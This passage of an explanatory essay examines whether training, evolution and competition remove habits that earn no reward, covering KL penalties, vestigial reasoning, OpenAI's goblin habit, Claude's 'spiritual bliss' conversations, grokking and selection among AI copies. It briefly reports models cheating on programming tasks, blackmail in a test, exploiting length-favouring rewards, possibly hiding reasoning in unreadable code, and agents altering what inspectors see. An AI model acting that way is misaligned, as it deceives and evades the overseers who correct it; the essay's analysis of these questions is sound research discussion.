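Δ*z* is the change in the average of each trait, and *β* is the gradient of fitness with respect to those traits. *G* (not MacKay's *G*) is a table of how much genetic variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together. If a trait has no genetic variation, as seems to be true of the sex of calves, selection does not change it. If two traits share genes, selection on one also changes the other. Ordinary gradient descent does not need existing variation, because it can change any parameter that affects the score.

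### What the human example still shows

Evolution and neural network training both improve a measure through small local changes, without foresight and without checking why an organism or network does well by it. This similarity is enough to support the weak claim that a mind can succeed by some criterion without having that criterion as its goal. One clear example proves that this can happen, and humans are one, whether we think of fitness as evolution's target or merely as a measure.

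A single example can't tell us how often optimisation produces minds indifferent to what they were optimised for. To get from the human case to "vanishingly unlikely", one would have to show that training resembles selection in the respects that made people indifferent to fitness. Those included our ancestors' lack of any concept of fitness, selection's indirect influence on the brain through the genome, and the long wait for any correction, and training shares none of them fully.

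Some defenders of the book say that critics have misread it on this point. They say the analogy is meant to show only that the link between training and motives is complicated. In their view, the pessimism comes from further premises: that some of the complications are hard to notice and hard to fix, and that some appear only once an AI has reflected on its goals or built a successor. This reading makes the argument stronger, but support for those premises has to come mostly from somewhere other than evolution.

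### Is there now better evidence than an analogy?

The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) argues that people should stop using the analogy as evidence about AI. It compares the argument to claiming that the war between Russia and Ukraine must have caused fewer than a million casualties because most wars do. That statistic might be a reasonable starting point for someone who knew nothing else, but almost any report from the war would outweigh it. Evolution may have been a reasonable guide in 2005, when there were no capable AI systems to study, but researchers can now train a network and look at what it does. The essay accepts the weak claim about criteria and goals but argues that evolution supports little else.

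Defenders of the analogy reply that present models have never had the chance to take over, so their good behaviour doesn't reveal what they would do with one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a chatbot's claim to be friendly is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it made such claims. On this view, there is no direct evidence yet about how a model would act if it could take over, so the comparison with human evolution is still useful.

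Barnett and colleagues object that one could use this reasoning to suspect anyone of anything. An office worker who brings in home-made biscuits might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody takes that seriously without some specific sign. The example is less reassuring about AI, because we trust the office worker partly from knowing a great deal about other humans, who rarely poison their workmates, and we have no comparable record for very powerful AI.

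The two sides also disagree about the existing evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite bad behaviour in recent models, including cheating on programming tasks and blackmail in a test scenario, as signs of alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people cheat and blackmail too, so the cases look more like human vices. The cheating seems to fit either description, since a person or an alien could find that faking a result is easier than achieving it.

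The essay is right about everyday habits. Anyone who wants to know whether training removes digressions, jokes or flattery can run the experiment, and the result will be better evidence than any number of facts about human celibacy. There is no direct evidence about an AI far more powerful than any present system, so people have to extrapolate. They can extrapolate from human evolution, but it is a single case that differs from training in many known ways, so it should carry little weight compared with trends across successive generations of models.

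### Is training more like growing up?

Barnett and colleagues think that gradient descent more closely resembles the way a human brain learns. Both processes directly change the connections that produce behaviour. In this comparison, people mostly get what they train for. For example, if a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, we can predict that the child will come to think so too.

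The example supports a narrower conclusion than that. Medieval Christians learned that usury was a sin, yet many merchants earned interest by disguising it as profit from exchanging currencies. Their upbringing reliably taught them what to condemn, but shaped their behaviour less reliably when there was money to be made. Pope also prefers the comparison with lifetime learning, but considers it only slightly informative, since it takes very little to be more informative than evolution.

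In *Human Values Are Contingent*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of raising an AI like a child. They argue that an upbringing works because of the brain that receives it. We wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe, probably because we predict other people's feelings with the same machinery that produces our own. A network has no toes and no pain of its own to start from, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. The stories and rebukes used to raise a child might therefore affect it quite differently.

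A network lacks a child's evolved inheritance, so it may not respond as a child does. But that lack also gives developers more control than parents have. Parents can't choose what their child's brain finds rewarding, because natural selection settled most of that long ago. A child may enjoy sweets, showing off and tormenting a younger brother, and the parents have to work against those pleasures with praise and punishment. Developers decide what earns reward, much as breeders decide which traits to select, and the comparison with childhood misses this.

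A network has usually learned to predict human writing before it starts reinforcement learning, which gives it something like an inheritance. That writing is full of jokes, games, poems and quarrels. If a trained model still makes jokes, it may have learned them from that writing, and later training may not have penalised them. The jokes would then be poor evidence that optimisation produces or protects a sense of humour.

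Gradient descent can change a network's early habits more directly than any upbringing can change a child's inborn drives. A young monk's teachers can influence what he does about sexual desire, but they can't remove it. A network's early habits and later lessons are stored in the same parameters, and developers can change all of them.

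## What does training do to behaviour that earns no reward?

Developers can change every parameter in a network, but training favours or discourages a habit only if the habit affects the reward. Suppose a chatbot has learned from human writing to end some of its answers with a joke. In reinforcement learning, it writes several answers to each question, and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If jokes have no effect on the reward, joking answers will beat the average as often as plain ones, and over many questions the increases and decreases in joking will cancel out.

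### How hard does reward push?

Let *q* be the probability that an answer contains a joke, and let *D* be the average reward of answers with a joke minus the average reward of answers without one. Suppose that one parameter sets the log-odds of joking, ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)], and does nothing else. A small increase in this parameter raises *q* at the rate *q*(1 − *q*), and the average reward rises by *D* for each unit of *q*. The push on the parameter is therefore

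*q*(1 − *q*)*D*

When *D* is zero, training exerts no systematic push on the habit, however long it lasts. The push is also weak when the habit is rare. It is about 250 times weaker for a joke that appears in one answer in a thousand than for one that appears in half of them. A habit that lowers reward may therefore survive training if it hardly ever shows up there.

No batch of answers is perfectly balanced. If the joking answers in one batch happen to be more accurate, training makes joking slightly more likely, even though the jokes didn't improve the accuracy. These accidents resemble genetic drift, since they are as likely to reduce joking as to increase it.

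Training can also push neutral habits in a particular direction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) treats each whole answer as a separate option. In its model, the push on an option is its probability multiplied by its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose a chatbot gives a correct answer with a joke 40% of the time, the same answer without a joke 20% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The push is 0.16 on the joking answer and 0.08 on the plain one, so the joking answer becomes more common relative to the plain one even though the joke earns no extra reward.

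Here, the ratio between two equally rewarded habits shifts towards whichever was more common at the start, whereas under natural selection two equally fit variants would on average keep the same ratio. The effect weakens as wrong answers disappear, because the correct ones then earn close to the average reward. In a test with several equally good solutions, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard algorithm ended up choosing one of them most of the time. A language model probably falls between their case and the single-parameter one, because the same parameters affect many answers.

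### What does the KL penalty preserve?

Many developers also penalise a model for departing from the version they started with. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write *π*₀(*y*) for the starting model's probability of giving answer *y*, and *π*(*y*) for the current model's probability. The divergence is the average of ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)] over the answers the current model gives. Training then tries to maximise

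average reward − *β* × KL divergence

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model close to sensible language and to the kinds of answer that the reward model learned to judge.

The best possible result has a simple form. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must gain nothing. This requires *r*(*y*) − *β* ln[*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)] to be the same for every answer, where *r*(*y*) is the reward. Rearranging gives

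*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

When two answers differ only in a joke that lowers the reward by *c*, dividing one answer's probability by the other's cancels *Z*, so training multiplies the joke's starting odds by exp(−*c*/*β*). With *β* = 0.1, a joke that lowers the reward by 0.05 keeps exp(−0.5), or about 61%, of its starting odds. One that lowers it by 0.5 keeps exp(−5), or about 0.7%. If the chatbot originally joked in 20% of its answers, after training it would joke in about 13% of them in the first case and in about one in 600 in the second.

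| Cost of the habit in reward | Odds kept, *β* = 0.1 | Odds kept, *β* = 0.01 | Odds kept, *β* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.05 | 61% | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | Almost none | Almost none |

Training has little effect on a habit that lowers reward by much less than *β*, somewhat as selection has little effect on fitness differences below the drift threshold. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that answers with equal rewards keep their starting ratio at every value of *β*, as the first row implies. Weakening the KL penalty therefore does not remove a habit that leaves reward unchanged. But a weak penalty makes tiny differences in reward decisive, and at *β* = 0.001 the optimum may consist almost entirely of one answer.

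Real training only approaches this optimum, and a strong penalty can stop the model from learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes tests on a small language model with six values of *β* between 0.001 and 0.3. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the model's answers about as varied as before training, and the model solved 82.5% of the problems within eight attempts. On another task, MathIR, the model solved only 21% with the same penalty, but 82% with a method that rehearsed earlier correct solutions.

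### Reasoning that no longer helps

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If developers reward only the final answer, text that has no effect on that answer doesn't change the reward. Caleb Biddulph (2025) argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that much of this text is left over from training, like an organ that has lost its function.

The main evidence comes from an experiment with invented loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to follow simple hidden rules, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned the rules but rarely mentioned the deciding attribute in its reasoning. For Biddulph's essay, Arditi then forced the trained model to answer without writing any reasoning. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under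 instructions that no longer asked for an analysis, compared with 99.5% when it wrote out its reasoning.

Biddulph concludes that the reasoning was vestigial and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar situation. This is possible, but the model's error rate rose from 0.5% to at least 19%, so the written reasoning may still have helped. The experiment is stronger evidence that the model could often apply the rule without writing anything.

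A second result explains how such text might arise. Arditi and colleagues varied the hidden rule and compared how often the model mentioned the relevant attribute before and after training. Mentions tended to increase if they had initially been correlated with correct decisions, and to decrease if they had been correlated with wrong ones. For example, when the rule was to approve people whose expenses exceeded their income, an untrained model that discussed income would usually reach the wrong decision. Training then favoured reasoning about something else, such as the applicant's master's degree. The degree had no bearing on the decision, but discussing it kept the model from discussing income.

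Some habits of reasoning seem to have little effect on reward from the start. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* reports that suppressing the internal signal behind these interruptions made them about half as frequent, yet several families of models gave correct answers as often as before, in mathematics and elsewhere. In the one model that the researchers examined closely, three of the four parts of the mechanism existed before reinforcement learning. The remaining interruptions could still have been useful, so the result doesn't show that all of them are decorative.

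Judging such text by its appearance is risky. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examines 14 models, some of which mix random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at a threshold of legibility, accuracy fell by 53%. The cut may also have removed some sensible steps, but at least some of the gibberish was evidently useful. Like play and music, it might look useless to an observer and still bring a net benefit.

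### Charging for length

A habit that had no effect on the reward will lower it if developers add a penalty. Without a penalty for length, a model has good reason to ramble, since another check might catch a mistake and the extra words don't reduce its reward. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves that when the reward depends only on the outcome, it is always best to keep thinking. The paper therefore recommends changing the reward, for instance by subtracting a small amount for each step.

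Suppose a developer subtracts 0.001 from the reward for every word and uses a *β* of 0.1. A 50-word joke then lowers the reward by 0.05 and keeps 61% of its starting odds, while a 500-word digression lowers it by 0.5 and keeps under 1%. The same penalty per word nearly eliminates long digressions but leaves many short ones.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) compares training with and without a length penalty. Without the penalty, the model's final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers interpret this as the model exploiting a reward that favoured long answers. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together, and the answers were shorter than without it.

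*APR* (2026) warns that a simple length penalty may also remove necessary steps, because it applies to the whole response and can't identify which parts are redundant. One way to reduce this risk, described in *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), is to penalise only correct answers and compare each with the shortest correct answer to the same question. A long solution then incurs little penalty if the problem requires it. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) separates text before the correct answer first appears from text after it. The later text is safer to cut, because the argument may depend on some of the earlier repetition.

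A reader of Biddulph's essay guessed that a length penalty would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning. Biddulph agreed and expected that the loan model would eventually write no reasoning at all, but worried that the penalty would also encourage models to pack their reasoning into a code that people cannot read. Neither had tested these predictions.

### Where the goblins came from

Other habits seem unrewarded because nobody has noticed that the reward favours them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one that began to attract attention after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more frequent, mostly in metaphors.

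The company later found that the word appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". These made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, a rate nearly 80 times that of other responses. OpenAI also compared answers to the same tasks with and without goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures.

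In the earlier formula, *D* was positive. With a *β* of 0.1, an accidental bonus of 0.05 multiplies a habit's odds by about 1.65, and a bonus of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. Training had rewarded the habit, but a developer who looked only at the finished model might conclude that it was a pointless habit that training had not removed.

Mentions of goblins also spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. As they became more common in training with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI thinks later training made this worse by using earlier models' answers as examples to imitate. A habit can persist in this way after its reward has gone, somewhat as a celibate religious order can last by recruiting members.

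OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and it still had the habit. In its coding tool, OpenAI instructed the model not to mention such creatures, which suppressed the habit without removing the underlying tendency.

OpenAI does not describe a second training run that was identical except for the reward, so its account of the spread is based on correlations. The direct comparison of scores is stronger evidence because it shows what the reward favoured.

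### When two copies of Claude talk

In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a stranger habit in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on how it had tested the model. Researchers had two copies of the model talk to each other, with almost no instructions except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100% of cases, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or silence. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times per conversation.

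Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. Even when the model had a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests. But when the researchers let the copies end their conversations, the copies stopped after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual stage.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer describes conversations between copies of Claude as a kind of feedback loop, in which a weak tendency could have a large effect. If each reply contained 10% more spiritual language than the one before, there would be about 17 times as much after thirty turns. A human user would normally change the subject long before then. If training rarely included long conversations between copies, it would have had little opportunity to penalise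 the result, whatever reward such a conversation might have earned.

The absence of intentional training does not show that the behaviour was unaffected by reward. Developers may have rewarded warmth, agreement or interest in ideas, and two copies with these qualities could have amplified them. The goblins also emerged without anyone intending them.

The habit did not last either. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a repeat of the experiment with several generations of models, using 200 conversations for each. The spiritual ending appeared in 32% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end.

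One apparently aimless habit replaced another, which looks a little like drift, but Anthropic doesn't report why the spiritual ending disappeared. Its researchers might have trained against it, or it might have vanished as a side effect of one of the many other changes between generations.

### How weight decay clears out unused mechanisms

Some training methods can remove a mechanism that has no effect on the network's errors. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. The training signal keeps restoring the useful parameters, so only the others shrink towards zero.

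The clearest demonstration comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly learned to answer all of these correctly, but failed on the others for thousands of rounds of training before rather suddenly learning those too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

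Nanda and colleagues worked out how the final network did the sums. It turned each number into a rotation around a circle and combined the rotations, using waves of only five main frequencies. They then tracked how this method developed during training by deleting either those frequencies or everything else from the network's output. In the first 1,400 rounds, the network memorised its examples. Between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method gradually formed alongside the memorised answers. From then until about round 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and performance on new pairs improved sharply.

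The memorised solution had made no errors on the training examples, so a score based only on errors did not penalise it. But it needed larger parameters than the general method. In this experiment, weight decay shrank each parameter by 0.1% per round, which would halve a parameter in about 690 rounds if nothing else changed it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never learned to answer new pairs.

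In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks that learned other mathematical operations went through the same clean-up. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma and colleagues, 2023) argues that weight decay favours whichever mechanism achieves the same result with smaller parameters. Memorising takes more capacity as the number of examples grows, while a general method does not. With few enough examples, memorising should therefore need smaller parameters, and weight decay should remove the general method instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that experiments confirmed this effect, which researchers call ungrokking.

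The strength of the decay matters too. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes research in which too little decay left networks with memorised answers, and too much kept them from learning the general method.

Weight decay could therefore plausibly remove a habit that earns no reward, but it may be far too slow in a large model. In a run that shrank parameters by one ten-millionth per step, ten thousand steps would reduce an unused parameter by only 0.1%. The parameters behind a chatbot's jokes probably also help it understand other people's jokes, in which case the training signal would keep restoring them. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models have many more mechanisms than their small network, which had a single task.

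### Would longer training remove more?

With a fixed KL penalty, training has an end point, after which further training removes nothing. But developers often train in stages, and may measure departures from the latest model instead of the original one. Suppose each stage reaches its optimum, and a joke lowers the reward by 0.05 with a *β* of 0.1. The joke's odds fall to 61% of their original value after one stage, and to under 1% (0.61 to the tenth power) after ten. Repeated stages can therefore remove a habit that lowers reward only slightly, even though one stage would mostly leave it alone. If the joke didn't lower the reward, its odds would stay the same through all ten stages.

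Long training can also destroy useful behaviour. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from two families on reasoning problems, using five versions of reinforcement learning. In each version, accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly, because the models had come to rely on a single strategy and lost access to others that they still needed for some problems. This happened even in the two versions that included a fixed penalty for departing from a reference model. Huang and colleagues show mathematically that such a penalty can't stop models from relying on one strategy when the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to the penalty's weight, *β*. When the researchers deliberately kept several strategies in use, accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than with the methods they compared.

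The models lost these strategies within a single type of training, which shows that long training can remove useful behaviour as well as waste. A strategy can disappear because it earns less reward on most problems, even if it is the only one that works on a few.

The effect of long training on values is harder to predict. Developers can count how often a model mentions goblins, but its motives are less visible. Two motives that lead to the same answers, such as honesty and a wish to seem honest, also earn the same reward. Whether a motive lowers reward depends on the task. Curiosity, for example, wouldn't lower the reward of an AI agent that had unlimited time, but it could if developers rewarded speed. Training might then weaken the agent's curiosity, or might only teach it to ignore interesting distractions when it has a deadline.

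None of these experiments can distinguish between those outcomes, because they measured words, accuracy and internal mechanisms for particular tasks. To find out, researchers would have to give a model a preference that lowers its reward by a known amount, train it for a long time, and then offer it choices in which acting on the preference doesn't lower its reward.

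## Would competition or self-revision remove what evolution left in place?

Selection on humans is slow, partly because a human generation takes about 28 years. People also can't delete their drives, however much they dislike them. But a program can copy itself in minutes, and an AI that is good enough at programming might rewrite its own motives. Play and art could therefore disappear among AI systems even if they survive all of human evolution.

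### All work and no fun

Bostrom describes how competition might remove what evolution left in place, in a scenario he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy jokes, games, art and friendship for their own sake. The dispositions behind these pleasures helped our ancestors reproduce, but they may not keep doing so. In the scenario, the agents that spread fastest do nothing but drab, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". They may be conscious, but they have lost most of what makes life worth living.

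In a companion scenario, human minds run on computers and outsource arithmetic, conversation and eventually decisions to specialised programs. Some minds prefer to do these things themselves, but more efficient ones gradually displace them.

Bostrom thinks digital minds would face much harsher competition than people do. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes more than a decade to mature. A copied mind is mature at once, so a population of them might double in days. Even if they spread through space at the speed of light, their resources could not keep up with repeated doubling. Average income would fall until the copies could barely pay for the resources they needed. Any agent that spent part of its income on fun would then make fewer copies of itself.

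The earlier formula for the speed of selection implies that a common variant that lowers human reproduction by 1% takes about 12,000 years to become rare. A variant with the same disadvantage would take 12 years in AI systems that made new copies every ten days.

Selection needs inherited differences, which perfect copies lack. Bostrom notes that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligible. But new kinds of agent could still arise through learning, or when minds exchange parts, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. He doubts that anyone could stop such agents from appearing without banning experimentation altogether.

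Playful agents could also lose without dying out. If the law protected their property, they might survive in the same numbers while harder-working rivals took everything not yet owned. Play would persist, but as a shrinking part of the world. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster, because the rivals would use up resources that could have supported better lives.

### Would display save art?

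Bostrom has three doubts about whether play and art would survive as costly signals. Many of nature's showiest displays attract mates, and agents that copy themselves don't need mates. They may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches, and an auditor might be able to inspect a digital mind directly. Finally, the displays that survive may not be worth having, since competitive destruction of property, as in the potlatch, is also a costly signal.

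The objection that AI systems have no mates to attract is weaker for music than for peacocks' tails. The Swedish twin study found little sign that musical people attract more partners, and Samuel Mehr and colleagues think that groups make music partly to show rivals how well they work together. Coalitions of AI systems might need to show their rivals the same thing.

Easier verification is a more serious threat, because it would make every kind of display less useful. If rivals could read the commitments of a coalition's members directly, the coalition would gain nothing by showing them through dance. But this would require reliable inspection. Developers currently get only a partial picture of what happens inside a network, and an agent that could alter what an inspector sees would make inspection much less useful. In that case, displays that are hard to fake would still be useful.

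### Did harsh competition create play and affection?

Beren Millidge thinks this kind of pessimism overlooks where human drives came from. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, a talk from December 2025, begins with plankton. They compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced the rest. An organism can't use the same energy for two abilities, so species specialise. When one species becomes very common, others also gain by evolving ways to exploit or resist it.

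Competition can preserve variety, but that variety need not include anything enjoyable. Millidge's argument about values is that individuals who work together usually beat those who fight alone, so selection favours the drives that make cooperation possible.

A standard example from game theory shows when cooperation pays. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points in every round in which they both cooperate and 1 point when both cheat. An agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. The partner never cooperates again after being cheated, and after each round the probability of another is *w*. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *w*) on average, while cheating from the start earns 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is better when

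3/(1 − *w*) > 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), so *w* > ½

Even an entirely selfish agent will cooperate if it expects to meet its partner again. Millidge lists six conditions under which such cooperation produces values like ours, and discusses how AI systems might differ from humans on each.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | The others can unite against a bully | One system might become stronger than all the rest together |
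| Gains from working together | Both sides have a reason to cooperate | Systems with a single obsession may have little to trade |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to discourage it | Systems might read each other's minds, making cheating impossible |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats pay for it later | Better memories would strengthen this |
| Good communication | Agents can reach agreements | Systems might share thoughts directly, or even merge |
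| Limited computing power | Simple rules such as "don't steal" are worth having | Systems might calculate the best moment to cheat |

All six conditions concern cooperation. In Millidge's account, play and curiosity are drives to explore, so they depend instead on agents having to find things out for themselves. Young rats seem to wrestle because they are not born with the skills they will need as adults. A copy of a trained AI has its skills from the start, so childhood play could lose its purpose even if all six held. Curiosity might last longer, since a changing world always contains something new to learn.

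A reader commenting on the talk questioned whether useful cooperation is enough. The reader distinguished caring about friends for their own sake from cooperating out of habit. People drop habits easily when circumstances change. For example, the reader had learned as a child to ask parents for lifts, and stopped soon after growing up. An AI that was good at strategy could likewise explore, cooperate or play whenever it was useful, without enjoying any of it.

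In the discussion, one commenter objected that no natural force reliably produces goodness. The respondent conceded that competition does not always do so, claiming only that it can and that it did among humans, and added that cooperation among AI systems might leave humans out. This weaker claim is much easier to defend. It is enough to rebut the view that competition must destroy everything we value, but it gives little idea of how likely the good outcome is.

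### Rivals that want only growth

Competition can remove some things whose loss leaves everybody worse off. Suppose that two groups of AI systems would each like to spend a tenth of their time playing, but either group would fall behind if it played while the other worked. Both would gain from an agreement to take that time off. If they could inspect each other's plans, they might keep the agreement more reliably than humans would.

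Even without an agreement, an agent's values don't have to put it at a disadvantage. An agent that wants to compose music and one that wants to make paperclips both need resources first, so the composer can copy the paperclip maker's strategy and write its music later. The strategy-stealing assumption, named by Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can always do this.

The assumption looks doubtful if a rival wants only growth. It might burn almost all the resources in one place to reach the next slightly sooner, which would be pointless for anyone who wanted those resources for something else. It would also have no interest in an agreement to rest. Agents may also be at a disadvantage for other reasons, such as refusing to lie or having to protect fragile humans.

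Play is especially vulnerable because an agent that postpones all play for as long as it has rivals behaves just like one that doesn't care for play. While the postponed desire has no effect on behaviour, selection would neither remove nor preserve it, and a later redesign might discard it.

Bostrom's preferred remedy is to change which kinds of agent thrive. Laws and institutions already help to determine this, so a society could tax the kinds of efficiency that threaten worthwhile lives and subsidise the lives themselves. He doubts that a free market would do this, partly because everyone would leave someone else to pay. The policy would probably require what he calls a singleton, a world with a single independent decision-maker at the highest level. A singleton would also be dangerous, since a power strong enough to stop ruthless agents everywhere could stop anything else it chose to.

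### Can people make a costly trait pay?

People could also directly reward a trait that uses up its bearer's resources, and this would not require a world authority. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* models this for alignment, which takes up a share *c* of the resources of a running copy of an AI.

Humans try to reward the copies that serve them, but they make mistakes. They reward an aligned copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. If the reward is a fraction *B* of a copy's normal output, the aligned copy expects *sB* and the selfish one (1 − *s*)*B*. The difference is *rB*, where *r* = 2*s* − 1. Provided that humans do better than chance, selection favours full alignment when

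*rB* ≥ *c*

This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human judgement in place of relatedness. Suppose that alignment uses 10% of a copy's resources. If humans judge correctly 90% of the time, *r* is 0.8 and a reward of 12.5% of normal output is enough. If they are right only 55% of the time, *r* is 0.1 and the reward has to equal the copy's entire normal output. If they guess at random, no reward is large enough.

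Some alignment can survive even without such rewards. Copies of one AI share software and infrastructure, so a single failure could disable them all. Suppose that this happens with probability *p* in each generation, that only humans can restore the copies, and that they restore only aligned ones. If a share *f* of the copies is aligned, the number that survive a failure is proportional to *f*, while growth in normal times is proportional to 1 − *cf*. Long-run growth depends on the average logarithm,

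*p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *cf*)

which is greatest at *f* = *p*/*c*, as long as *p* is no larger than *c*. With a 2% chance of failure and a 10% cost, selection favours an AI that uses a fifth of its copies to serve humans, as a kind of insurance. But once the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can, the insurance is no longer worth buying and the favoured share falls to zero.

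Play would likewise persist, much as lapdogs do, if people could recognise playful AI systems and rewarded them, but it might not last long after the rewards stopped. In an example from the paper, aligned AI systems reproduce 5% less than selfish ones in each generation, and AI systems go through 50 generations in one human generation. Once people stop favouring alignment, the ratio of fully aligned to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within a single human generation.

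The model assumes that copies of an AI choose independently whether to serve humans. If they all made the same choice, the AI could not insure itself with a fifth of its copies, and selection would favour either complete alignment or none. Nobody has measured *p*, *c* or *s* for real systems, so the thresholds are not forecasts.

### Would an agent delete its own curiosity?

An agent with no rivals might still lose a drive by deciding to remove it. Curiosity is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that any capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but they think the calculation mentioned earlier, of how useful each piece of information would be, could replace curiosity.

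Suppose a delivery robot has a route that takes 60 minutes. A second route, which it has never tried, is equally likely to take 40 minutes or 90. The second route averages 65 minutes, so without more information the robot will choose the first. If it could find out the second route's time in advance, it would take that route if it took 40 minutes and the first route otherwise, for an average of 50. The information would therefore save an average of 10 minutes, and looking for it makes sense if the search takes less time than that. If the robot will make the trip a hundred times, the information would save an average of 1,000 minutes.

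Now suppose that the second route takes either 70 minutes or 90. Learning which time is correct has no value, because the robot will choose the first route either way, but a curious robot might still check.

People often find useful things when they aren't looking for them, which seems to count in favour of curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could allow for such surprises in its calculations. If one in fifty odd patches of ground had hidden something worth 100 minutes, a look at the next one would be worth two minutes on average. They add that human curiosity is poorly tuned. People were satisfied for a long time with the explanation that Thor threw lightning bolts, and students often find the far more useful physics of lightning dull.

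They make a similar point about boredom. An agent that wanted to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake could try new recipes until trying more was no longer worthwhile, then eat only the best one forever. It would know that a human would get bored, but it would have no reason to mind.

The argument is convincing when applied to an agent that wants information only for its uses. Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving such an agent curiosity to giving people a drug that makes them love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries, and might make them worse if they stayed in the car park opening and closing doors.

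The argument is much less convincing for an agent that already loves discovery, and another of their examples helps to explain why. They imagine a pill that would make you care above all about making tiny titanium cubes. You would be glad afterwards that you had taken it, but you should still refuse it, because you have to judge the change by what you care about now. A curious agent could refuse to replace its curiosity on the same grounds. People behave similarly when they learn what inclusive fitness is and still don't adopt it as their goal.

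Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this exception in a footnote, which limits the pressure for efficiency to agents that "don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". They also accept that a language model may come to value useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. An AI rewarded for exploring early in its training, for example, may start to like exploring, although they expect the result to look unlike human curiosity.

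The effect of self-revision therefore depends largely on which drives the agent approves of. An Efe smoker who could edit his own mind might delete his craving for tobacco and keep his love of music. A curious AI with other goals might similarly give up puzzle games and keep its interest in science.

Calculation also uses time and energy. Working out whether a strange noise is worth looking into may take longer than looking, so a mind with limited computing power would keep some simple rules. But an agent can follow a rule about strange noises without enjoying what it finds, and can drop the rule as soon as it stops being useful.

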